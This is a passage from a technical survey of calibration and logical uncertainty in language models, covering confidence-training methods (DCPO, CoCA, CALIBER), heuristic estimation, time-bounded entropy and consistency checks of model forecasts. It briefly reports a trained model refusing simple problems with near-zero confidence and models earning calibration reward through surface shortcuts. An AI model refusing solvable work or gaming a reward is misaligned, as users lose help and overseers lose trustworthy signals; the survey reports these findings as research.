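Ma and colleagues argue that rewards for correctness and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Rewarding correctness strengthens responses that tend to be right, which also tend to state high confidence, while calibration requires lowering that confidence. Their proof treats the model's accuracy as fixed, but a rise in accuracy would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict may be milder than the proof suggests.

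DCPO avoids the conflict by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. On five mathematics benchmarks, it lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of correctness-only training. Its accuracy was 4.3% higher than RLCR's. But the conflict isn't severe in every set-up. COREA, and RLCR in its own study, didn't separate the rewards and lost at most about a point of accuracy on the tasks they trained on.

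CoCA separates the rewards in the same way. When Li and colleagues instead trained a model for correctness first and then for confidence alone, it began refusing to solve simple problems. When asked to find $x$ from two parallel vectors, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that it needed more context.

### CALIBER: a forecast and a verdict

A model trained with CALIBER states an advance forecast, reasons, answers, and then states its confidence in that answer. The reward for attempt $i$ is

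$$R_i = c_i + f_i + \bigl[1-(p_i^{\text{before}}-\hat p)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_i^{\text{after}}-c_i)^2\bigr],$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the response follows the required format and $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. In the example $\hat p$ is 0.25. The real training used 32 attempts per problem.

When Finlay and colleagues trained CALIBER with all the rewards active from the start, the forecasts settled on a handful of values early and never recovered. Like the other four methods, CALIBER uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that reinforces attempts whose reward is above their group's average. If all eight forecasts in the example are 0.80, each receives about 0.70, so none is above average and the rewards provide no signal for changing them. A forecast of 0.75 would receive only about 0.05 more, while a correct answer receives one point more than a wrong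 one.

Training ran for 500 steps in two stages. The first stage rewarded only the advance forecast and the format, and lasted 400 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps for a 30-billion-parameter one. The second stage added rewards for correctness and answer confidence.

The test used 1,000 held-out problems from BigMathDigits, a set of math problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with RLCR and with simplified ("lite") versions of the other methods, which didn't assign separate rewards to different tokens. CALIBER's scores are for its answer confidence.

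| | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 7B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| COREA-lite | 0.079 | 0.793 | 79.3% | 0.039 | 0.787 | 82.7% |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
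| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

On the 7B model, CALIBER's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the next best method, DCPO-lite. CALIBER's accuracy was 0.9 percentage points below correctness-only training and 2.1 below CoCA-lite. On the 30B model, CALIBER lost 1.6 points of accuracy, and several methods had nearly the same ECE. CoCA-lite's low ECE on that model is misleading, because its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.508).

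The ECE figures are probably a little too low for every method, because Finlay and colleagues saved each model every 100 steps and chose which version to report by its ECE and AUROC on these same 1,000 problems.

They then tested the chosen versions on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of the six comparisons, the exception being the 30B model on SimpleQA. Some improvements were large. On GPQA, for example, the 30B model's ECE was 0.025 with CALIBER, compared with 0.090 with the next best method.

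To test whether the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, training the advance forecast on individual outcomes and the answer confidence on the success rate. On BigMathDigits, the swap slightly improved the 7B model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024, but worsened the 30B model's from 0.022 to 0.087. On the unfamiliar sets, it worsened ECE in all six comparisons. The swapped training is described as 400 steps followed by 100, whereas CALIBER's 30B model had 100 followed by 400, so the schedule may explain part of the difference for the larger model.

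### The advance forecasts are less impressive

The scores above don't cover CALIBER's advance forecasts. Finlay and colleagues report the average forecast and the average answer confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these averages by the shares of right and wrong answers gives the overall averages.

| | Accuracy | Average advance forecast | Average answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
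| 7B, BigMathDigits | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 52% | 43% |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 59% | 71% |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 37% | 35% |
| 30B, BigMathDigits | 82% | 93% | 83% |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 89% | 59% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 89% | 68% |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 88% | 45% |

The smaller model's forecasts varied with its accuracy, although they were much too high on SimpleQA. The larger model forecast about a 90% chance of success on everything. On SimpleQA, its average forecast was 87.8% for questions it got right and 87.6% for those it got wrong. The larger model had spent 400 steps in the second stage, so perhaps the larger rewards again outweighed the forecast's training.

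Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER transfers well because the model first explicitly estimates whether it can solve the problem. That is hard to believe, at least for the larger model (30B). Its confidence in its answers was far better than those initial estimates, so the confidence can't have depended much on them.

CoCA's results for advance forecasts are better. Li and colleagues trained a 7B model on mathematics alone, and its forecasts had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, 0.16 on code and 0.26 on factual questions. CoCA scales the confidence rewards separately, so small differences between forecasts still affect training. Each forecast took about 10 tokens, compared with 840 for RLCR's confidence on mathematics.

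### Teaching a model to report its sampling agreement

Supervised fine-tuning is an alternative to reinforcement learning. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state confidence based on how often it gave the same answer. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and calculated the share of samples that gave each answer. They then used the known correct answers to convert these shares into confidences. For example, if answers that appear in 90% of samples are right only 70% of the time, a share of 0.9 becomes a confidence of 0.7. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on its own answers, each followed by one of five phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

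The trained model needs only one response to state its confidence. On MMLU, simply asking Llama-3.2-3B for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.548, and a method that compared 20 samples reached 0.646. Training raised it to 0.743, but accuracy fell to 53.2%, from 61.3% with the simple request. For Ministral-8B, AUROC rose from 0.587 to 0.693 and accuracy fell from 63.7% to 60.1%.

The highest of the five levels should mean a confidence of 80% to 100%. On MMLU, the two models' answers at this level were right about 76% and 77% of the time, slightly below that range. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, they were right 83% and 80% of the time.

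Like sampling agreement, this method cannot detect mistakes that the model repeats across samples. A wrong product that appears in all 100 samples gets the same label as other unanimous answers, probably "very high confidence". RLCR and CALIBER would instead train the confidence in that product toward 0. This would help on new problems only if the model could detect some feature that distinguishes such products from correct ones.

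### Checking work or recognising hard questions?

A model could earn much of the reward in these methods by learning which kinds of questions it usually gets wrong, as Lin and colleagues' version of GPT-3 may have done on CalibratedMath. Li and colleagues blame such shortcuts for the failures of predictors trained on a fixed record of a model's results. One such probe had an ECE of 0.12 on mathematics but 0.71 on code. CoCA updates its targets as the model improves, which may help, but the model can still earn reward by using any surface feature that predicts success. The probe's AUROC on mathematics was also higher than CoCA's, at 0.84 against 0.71.

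The comparison between RLCR and COREA-lite suggests that much of a model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones comes from recognising hard questions. COREA-lite's target is the same for every attempt at a question, so it never rewards a model for telling a right attempt from a wrong one. Yet it had a higher AUROC than RLCR in seven of eight comparisons in Finlay and colleagues' tests. COREA-lite's models could still read their own reasoning before stating a confidence, and long, laboured reasoning is a sign of a hard question.

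Other results suggest that the models do use information from the attempt itself. With CALIBER's 7B model on BigMathDigits, average confidence before answering was 16 percentage points higher for questions it got right than for those it got wrong. After answering, the difference was 29 points. For the 30B model, it grew from 2 points to 22. Damani and colleagues also found that the confidence of models trained with RLCR varied more between different solutions to a question than between repeated analyses of one solution. But a model could lower its confidence without finding a mistake, because the attempt showed that the question was hard.

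The transfer results show that the models learned more than patterns specific to one subject. The version of RLCR trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.72 on MATH-500 and 0.74 on GSM8K, although it was trained on questions with missing paragraphs and not on mathematics. The version trained on mathematics transferred less well, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.67 on five sets of non-mathematical questions.

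The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. On MATH-500, the HotpotQA version got 45.4% of the problems right and had a Brier score of 0.25, the same score it would have had by stating 45.4% every time. On CommonsenseQA, an easy set of everyday questions, it was right 91% of the time with an ECE of 0.30. On SimpleQA, a hard set, it was right 12% of the time with an ECE of 0.34. If it was underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA and overconfident throughout SimpleQA, its average confidence was about 61% on the first and 46% on the second, a difference of only 15 points when its accuracy differed by 79.

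A user with a new kind of problem should therefore collect some examples with known answers and use them to correct the model's stated confidence before treating it as a probability. Researchers could test whether training teaches a model to check its work by comparing its confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question, as Kirin did with logic puzzles. Finlay and colleagues sampled at least three answers to every test question, so they may already have the data for this comparison.

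## What should a reasoner with a fixed computing budget believe?

Logical induction, the theory mentioned in the first section that treats probabilities as prices, makes guarantees only about the long run. It doesn't determine what probability a reasoner should give a statement after an hour of computing. Two other approaches deal with limited computation directly. Heuristic estimation is the study of how an estimate should change as a reasoner works through more arguments. Time-bounded entropy measures how unpredictable data remain for the best predictor that runs within a time limit.

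### Counting twin primes without finding them

Mathematicians often make good estimates of quantities they can't calculate exactly. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, trace many of these estimates to the habit of assuming independence. If we know the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ but not how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability of both, and revise the result if we later find a connection. The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, hopes to use such arguments to understand neural networks.

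Their main example is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were independent, each with the probability of about $1/\ln n$ mentioned in the first section, both would be prime with probability $1/\ln^2 n$. That gives roughly $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs below $N$, or about 5,200 below a million. Summing $1/\ln^2 n$ over every $n$ below a million, which allows for primes being more common among small numbers, gives 6,250.

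But $n$ and $n+2$ are not independent. Every prime except 2 is odd, and $n$ and $n+2$ are either both odd or both even, so the probability that both are odd is $\tfrac12$. Treating them as independent gives only $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, so the estimate should double.

For 3, independence gives a probability of $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac49$ that neither number is a multiple. In fact this happens only when $n$ leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability $\tfrac13$. The correction is

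$$\frac{1/3}{4/9} = \frac34,$$

and for any larger prime $p$ it is $(1-2/p)/(1-1/p)^2$.

| Connections taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,540 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,250 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The full set of corrections multiplies the first estimate by about 1.32 and brings it within 1% of the true count. Nobody has proved that the corrected estimate stays accurate for large $N$, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

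The correction for 2 is valid, but on its own it more than doubles the error. Christiano and colleagues expect even an ideal reasoner to meet valid arguments that make its estimate worse, so they don't require every argument to improve an estimate. They also warn that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them.

The estimated number of twin primes up to $N$ grows without limit. If we also treat different pairs as independent, we get a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many primes $n$ for which $n+1$ is also prime. This is false, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. So these probabilities account for chance but not for a connection that everyone has missed. To turn one into a degree of confidence, we would also need to know how often such arguments fail. Christiano and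 colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. This figure doesn't measure how often such arguments are right.

The method also works outside number theory. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Is there a 256-bit input that produces all zeros? If each of the $2^{256}$ possible inputs independently has a chance of $2^{-256}$, the probability is

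$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}} \approx 1 - \frac1e \approx 63\%.$$

The answer is already fixed, and checking every input would settle it, but 63% is a sensible probability for anyone who can't.

### What a good estimator would do

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that would do this kind of reasoning for any mathematical quantity. It takes a formal expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, which it does not have to find itself, and returns an estimate $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. It resembles a proof checker, but it always returns a best guess, even when the arguments are incomplete.

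Christiano and colleagues proposed six properties for a good estimator:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- It is linear, so its estimate of $aX + bY$ is $a$ times its estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times its estimate of $Y$.
- It respects proofs. Once it has a proof that $Y \ge 0$, no further argument can make its estimate of $Y$ negative.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
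- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change them either.
- Its estimate of $XY$ is the product of its estimates of $X$ and $Y$, unless an argument connects the two.

They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate takes the tightest bounds anyone has proved and returns the midpoint. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove which. Exactly one of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ equals 1, so linearity requires the four estimates to total 1, but the midpoint rule estimates each at one half, for a total of 2.

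Another candidate treats every step of a calculation as independent. Christiano and colleagues tried it on a small logic circuit whose output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Each intermediate value is 1 with probability 3/8, so the rule estimates the output at

$$2 \times \tfrac38 \times \tfrac58 = \tfrac{30}{64} \approx 0.47.$$

The two values depend on a shared input, though, and the true probability is 0.25. A more elaborate version tracks chosen correlations, but it often returns probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

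### An estimator that can't predict its own errors

An estimator can have all six properties and still be bad. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for a further requirement, based on the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

They illustrate it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no arguments, each digit should count as 4.5, so the estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78. An estimator that had read none of the proofs should also answer 90 when asked what it will estimate after reading them. If it expected a lower figure, it should lower its estimate now. In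 general, for a smaller set of arguments $\Pi'$ contained in $\Pi$,

$$\mathbb{G}\bigl(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

This is the martingale property, applied to arguments instead of observations. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's error also be unpredictable from its other estimates.

An estimator might satisfy the equation with a trick, by checking whether the question is about its own future estimate and, if so, returning its present one. The equation is also hard to use when searching for an estimator, because even its simplest cases involve the estimator's own code.

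Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that doesn't refer to itself. They average over a collection $D$ of similar problems and compare the estimate $f$ with some easily computed quantity $X$. The estimate is accurate with respect to $X$ if

$$E_D\bigl[(Y - f)X\bigr] = 0.$$

Adding $cX$ to the estimate $f$ gives the lowest squared error when $c = E_D[(Y-f)X]/E_D[X^2]$, so accuracy means that adding a multiple of $X$ would not improve the estimate. Calibration under log loss similarly meant that no simple adjustment could lower the loss.

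Christiano and colleagues tested this idea on two problems. One was estimating the average product of $n$ correlated, normally distributed variables with mean zero. This average equals a sum with one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs. There are 3 ways for four variables and 654,729,075 for twenty, so a practical estimate adds up only some of the terms. Combining two such estimates by linear regression requires knowing how many terms they share, or some terms will count twice. They proved that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No fast method for that is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

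The proof rules out a fast way to find the exact weights unless such counting is also fast. It doesn't cover more complicated ways of combining the estimates, although Christiano and colleagues conjecture that these fail too. They also showed that random sampling can find approximate weights in reasonable time if the estimates aren't nearly redundant.

The other problem was the permanent of a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$. Three presumptions of independence lead to three estimates:

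- Half the product of the row totals is $3 \times 7 / 2 = 10.5$.
- Half the product of the column totals is $4 \times 6 / 2 = 12$.
- One eighth of the square of the grand total is $10^2 / 8 = 12.5$.

A natural way to combine them is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the third, which gives $10.5 \times 12 / 12.5 = 10.08$, but this does not satisfy the accuracy condition. Linear regression does, but it gives negative estimates for some grids that contain no negative numbers, whose permanents cannot be negative.

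Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was not an adequate replacement. Besides these two problems, the choice of the collection $D$ seems arbitrary. They had neither a formal version of the principle nor an estimator that satisfied them. They describe an estimator from Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), that is linear and respects proofs when applied to logic circuits, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates. They also hadn't settled how an estimator should respond to cherry-picked arguments, such as one that adds up only the positive terms of a long sum.

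So heuristic estimation can't yet supply a probability for an arbitrary statement, but it does identify a gap in logical induction. A logical inductor, a process whose probabilities no efficient betting strategy can exploit, wouldn't automatically become more confident in the twin prime conjecture because of the argument above. The inductor would give weight to such arguments only after they had predicted well in other cases.

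### Better forecasts from more computation

A predictor trained by log loss also learns from how its forecasts turn out. Suppose it has to forecast whether $n$ and $n+2$ are both prime, for many random $n$ below a million. The table shows the best forecasts for four amounts of checking, ignoring the pair 3 and 5. Loss is in bits, using base-2 logarithms.

| What the predictor has time to check | Best forecast | Average loss |
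|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82% every time | 0.068 bits |
| Whether $n$ is odd | 1.6% if odd, 0% if even | 0.060 bits |
| The remainder of $n$ on division by 6 | 4.9% if it is 5, otherwise 0% | 0.047 bits |
| Whether both numbers are prime | 0% or 100% | 0 bits |

The answer for each $n$ is the same in every row, and all four sets of forecasts are calibrated. Each forecast is the share of successes among the cases the predictor can't tell apart, so a forecast of 4.9% isn't a mistake even when both numbers are prime.

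*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general measure. It starts with programs that assign probabilities to strings of $n$ bits, with the probabilities summing to 1. A program is a $T$-time model if it can calculate the probability of any string, and also draw random strings with those probabilities, within $T(n)$ steps.

For a random string $X$, which might be a whole dataset, they choose the $T$-time model $P^*$ that minimises

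$$|P| + E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the expected log loss. Its value for the chosen program is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, and the length of that program is the epiplexity, $S_T(X)$. Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random within the time limit, and epiplexity measures how much structure a predictor has to learn.

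A million tosses of a fair coin have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can give every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The length term also penalizes a program that predicts perfectly by storing all the answers. Because of that term, $H_T$ isn't always the lowest loss possible within the time limit, since a program that reduces the loss by 10 bits but is 20 bits longer won't be chosen.

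### Random to one observer and certain to another

A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. It is secure if no fast algorithm can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage $\varepsilon$. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length.

Take a generator that turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and an observer who knows the procedure but not the seed. With unlimited computing power, the observer can try all $2^{256}$ seeds and discard any that don't reproduce the bits seen so far. If wrong seeds match only by chance, the expected number left after 300 bits is

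$$\frac{2^{256}}{2^{300}} = 2^{-44}.$$

By then the observer almost certainly knows the seed and can predict the other 999,700 bits without error. The whole string contains at most 256 bits of uncertainty.

An observer limited to fast algorithms can do hardly any better than say 50% for every bit. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a seed of $k$ bits and an output of $n$ bits,

$$H_{\mathrm{Poly}} > n - 2 - n\,\varepsilon(k),$$

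while the epiplexity is close to a constant. The proof turns a good predictor into a way of detecting the generator. Suppose we flag every string to which the predictor gives at least $2^t$ times the probability $2^{-n}$ that it would have under fair coin tosses. Probabilities sum to 1, so there are at most $2^{n-t}$ such strings, and we flag a truly random string at most a fraction $2^{-t}$ of the time. Since the generator is secure, we can flag its output at most $\varepsilon$ more often than that. Adding up these limits for $t = 1, \dots, n$ shows that the predictor saves at most about $1 + n\varepsilon$ bits compared with saying 50% throughout.

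After the first 300 bits, the limited observer's uncertainty is almost entirely logical, because those bits determine the rest of the string. Even so, 50% is the best forecast for each later bit under log loss. It gives an average loss of 1 bit per bit of output, while 90% confidence in each guess would give about 1.74 bits. The same observer could compute the whole string quickly if given the seed.

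The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, although modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The theorem also describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't guarantee the security of any particular generator with a 256-bit seed.

### Simple rules that are hard to predict

Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates, which the starting row determines.

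| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | The loss quickly reached its minimum |
| 30 | Highest | Almost none | The loss hardly fell |
| 54 | Medium | High | The loss kept falling slowly |

Under rule 30, the models predicted no better than chance. Rule 54 produces patterns that move across the row and collide, and a model can predict some of the result by learning how these patterns behave.

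In another experiment, the models had to predict a row of 32 cells after 4 updates of rule 30, with $h$ of the starting cells hidden. The loss eventually fell to $h$ bits, the uncertainty that the hidden cells create. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if the models were trying all $2^h$ possible values of the hidden cells.

Prediction can also be harder in one direction than the other. Given a starting row, a model learned to predict 8 updates of rule 30 as well as possible. When it had to work backwards from the result to the starting row, its loss stayed above the minimum that unlimited computation would allow. Finzi and colleagues prove a related result about one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. If suitable one-way functions exist, no fast model that accurately predicts one in the forward direction can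 also satisfy Bayes' theorem, because that would require reversing the function. A reasoner with limited time may therefore have to give up some coherence to predict well.

The last experiment compared two ways of predicting rule 54. One model wrote the final row directly, and the other first wrote out intermediate rows, like a chain of thought. With little computation, the direct model did better. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The best way to predict can therefore change abruptly as the budget grows.

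### Whose budget, and which predictor?

Both measures depend on the time limit, so a set of arithmetic problems has no single time-bounded entropy, just as a model has no single chance of solving an open conjecture without a stated budget. Finzi and colleagues regard this dependence as the purpose of the definition, and it means that anyone who reports a value has to report the limit too. The generator theorem's distinction between fast and slow algorithms may be too coarse for real models. Finzi and colleagues suggest that smaller differences matter for transformers, such as whether the number of sequential steps is fixed or can vary, as a chain of thought allows.

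These quantities are harder to measure than to define. No one can search through every program that runs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues searched only among neural networks that they could train. This can make data look much more random than the definition implies. Simulating 48 updates of 64 cells takes only $48 \times 64 = 3{,}072$ applications of rule 30. A very short program could do this easily within the experiment's computing budget and predict the data with zero loss. The time-bounded entropy of the rule 30 data is therefore close to zero by the formal definition, but the measured value was high because training didn't find this program.

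Estimates of epiplexity are uncertain too. The easier of the two methods adds up how far the loss is above its final value at each point in training. It typically gives values several times larger than the more rigorous method does, though the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

For a predictor trained by log loss, "the best available" could mean the best program that runs within the computing budget or the best one that training can find. These differ greatly for rule 30. The trained models did about as well as forecasting 50% for every cell, but a programmer could have written a program that predicted every cell on the same computer.

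Time-bounded entropy is also a poor guide to a single question. Suppose the data consist of one distant digit of pi. A program that spreads its probability evenly over the ten possible digits has a loss of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A program with the right digit built in has no loss but needs about 3.3 more bits to specify the digit. The two totals are nearly equal, so the definition barely favours the even spread over a lucky guess. A program that stores many digits also gains nothing overall, and it fails on any digit it hasn't stored. We can therefore justify a forecast of one tenth by how well it does over many digits, but the definition doesn't single it out as the right belief about one of them.

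## Do language models' confidences fit these theories?

Theories of logical uncertainty describe ideal reasoners, but researchers can test some of their requirements on a language model's answers. If nobody can exploit a reasoner, its probabilities for related statements should be consistent with each other, and nobody should be able to predict whether they will rise or fall. Researchers have tested language models for both properties, though mostly on questions about the world and rarely on calculations.

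### Betting against inconsistent answers

Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to a statement $A$ and, in a separate conversation, 0.5 to "not $A$". At these probabilities, a fair price is 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if $A$ is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if $A$ is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so buying both guarantees a loss of 20 cents.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, score inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee, but in their version prices move as the trader buys and sells. A trader who moves the price of a statement from $p_0$ to $p'$ earns $\ln p' - \ln p_0$ dollars if it is true and $\ln(1-p') - \ln(1-p_0)$ if it is false. In the example, the trader moves the price of $A$ to some $p$ and the price of "not $A$" to $1-p$, and earns

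$$\ln\frac{p}{0.7} + \ln\frac{p}{0.5} \;\text{ if } A \text{ is true,} \qquad \ln\frac{1-p}{0.3} + \ln\frac{1-p}{0.5} \;\text{ if it is false.}$$

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, which is highest when they are equal. That happens at $p \approx 0.604$, where both are about 0.043. For any probabilities $a$ for a statement and $b$ for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

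This measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) each have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, but the profit is 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more, so the example clearly fails.

They used ten such checks on models from 2024, with questions from prediction markets and news articles. Forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including the rule that $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$, but weak for others. This may be partly because some checks are too easy to pass. A forecaster that assigns 50% to everything passes seven of the ten, including the negation check, but fails the product rule above because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is not 0.5.

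Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompts a model with several related questions and adjusts the answers until no trader could profit from inconsistencies among them. It did better on the consistency checks it was built to pass, but not on other consistency checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

These questions concern future events, so they involve more than logical uncertainty. But the method doesn't require knowing the answers, so Paleka and colleagues were able to make 3,000 checks on events that won't be settled until 2028. It would also suit open conjectures, which may take much longer to settle.

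Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models break the rules of probability systematically, in ways that resemble human errors. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of intermediate probability. The share of successes in a small sample follows the same pattern. With ten draws, its standard deviation is 0.158 if the true probability is 0.5, but 0.095 if it is 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths therefore compare the models to a theory in which people judge probabilities from a few mental samples.

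### When a model has to find the middle step

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a rule that links a probability to an unknown intermediate fact. Suppose a source reports a claim, and the model has to judge from the source's record whether it is careful or careless. If the model gives "careful" a probability of 0.7, and the claim 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless, then the claim's overall probability should be

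$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78.$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, along with the overall probability. If the model directly gives the claim 0.85, the two answers disagree. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, which here is

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \ln\frac{0.78}{0.22} \approx 0.47.$$

Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can come from inconsistent judgments or from sensitivity to wording. Potash therefore worded some questions three ways and estimated how much of the gap would remain if the effect of wording averaged out.

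| | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap is a root mean square over a subset of the questions, so a few large gaps can push it above the average.)

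The two most coherent models had average gaps under 2 percentage points. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap for different reasons. Averaging over several wordings would remove most of GLM's gap, but Gemini's judgments stayed inconsistent however Potash phrased the question. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with better coherence, either between models or between wordings of the same question.

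The gap depended heavily on the type of question. When a synthetic problem stated every probability, so the answer could be calculated, every model's average gap was 0.055 or less. When the problem used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several linked facts, the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

The good results on calculations are weak evidence about logical uncertainty, though, because a model that finishes every calculation correctly is automatically coherent: correct probabilities obey the rules of probability. The theories of logical uncertainty concern a reasoner that has to give probabilities before it finishes. Researchers could test this case by giving models the same problems with too little room to solve them, for example by requiring an immediate answer.

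Incoherence can still help users spot mistakes. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is unavoidable because two answers that disagree can't both be right, but a user can calculate the gap without knowing the correct answer. The sample was small, with 90 questions on this rule, and the models didn't all run at the same reasoning setting.

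In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model ranks its own solutions consistently, using 993 synthetic arithmetic problems among other tasks. They had a model write five solutions to a problem, compare pairs of them and rank all five, then repeated the comparisons with different pairs. In one illustration, all five solutions give the same wrong answer, so sampling agreement is perfect, but the solution ranked first in one round is ranked last in another.

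For the arithmetic problems, the task was to identify those where at least one of the five solutions was wrong. Combining the rankings with sampling agreement raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.997 for Amazon Nova Premier and from 0.899 to 0.929 for DeepSeek R1, and hardly changed it for three other models. This test favors agreement, because if five answers differ, at least one must be wrong. Any improvement therefore has to come mainly from problems where the model gave the same wrong answer five times.

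### Predictable changes of mind

The martingale property allows a reasoner's probability to change a great deal, as long as the changes average out. In the first section's multiplication, the guess had a 5/9 chance of passing the remainder check, which would raise its probability from 50% to 90%, and a 4/9 chance of failing, which would lower it to zero. The average is still 50%:

$$\tfrac59 \times 0.9 + \tfrac49 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

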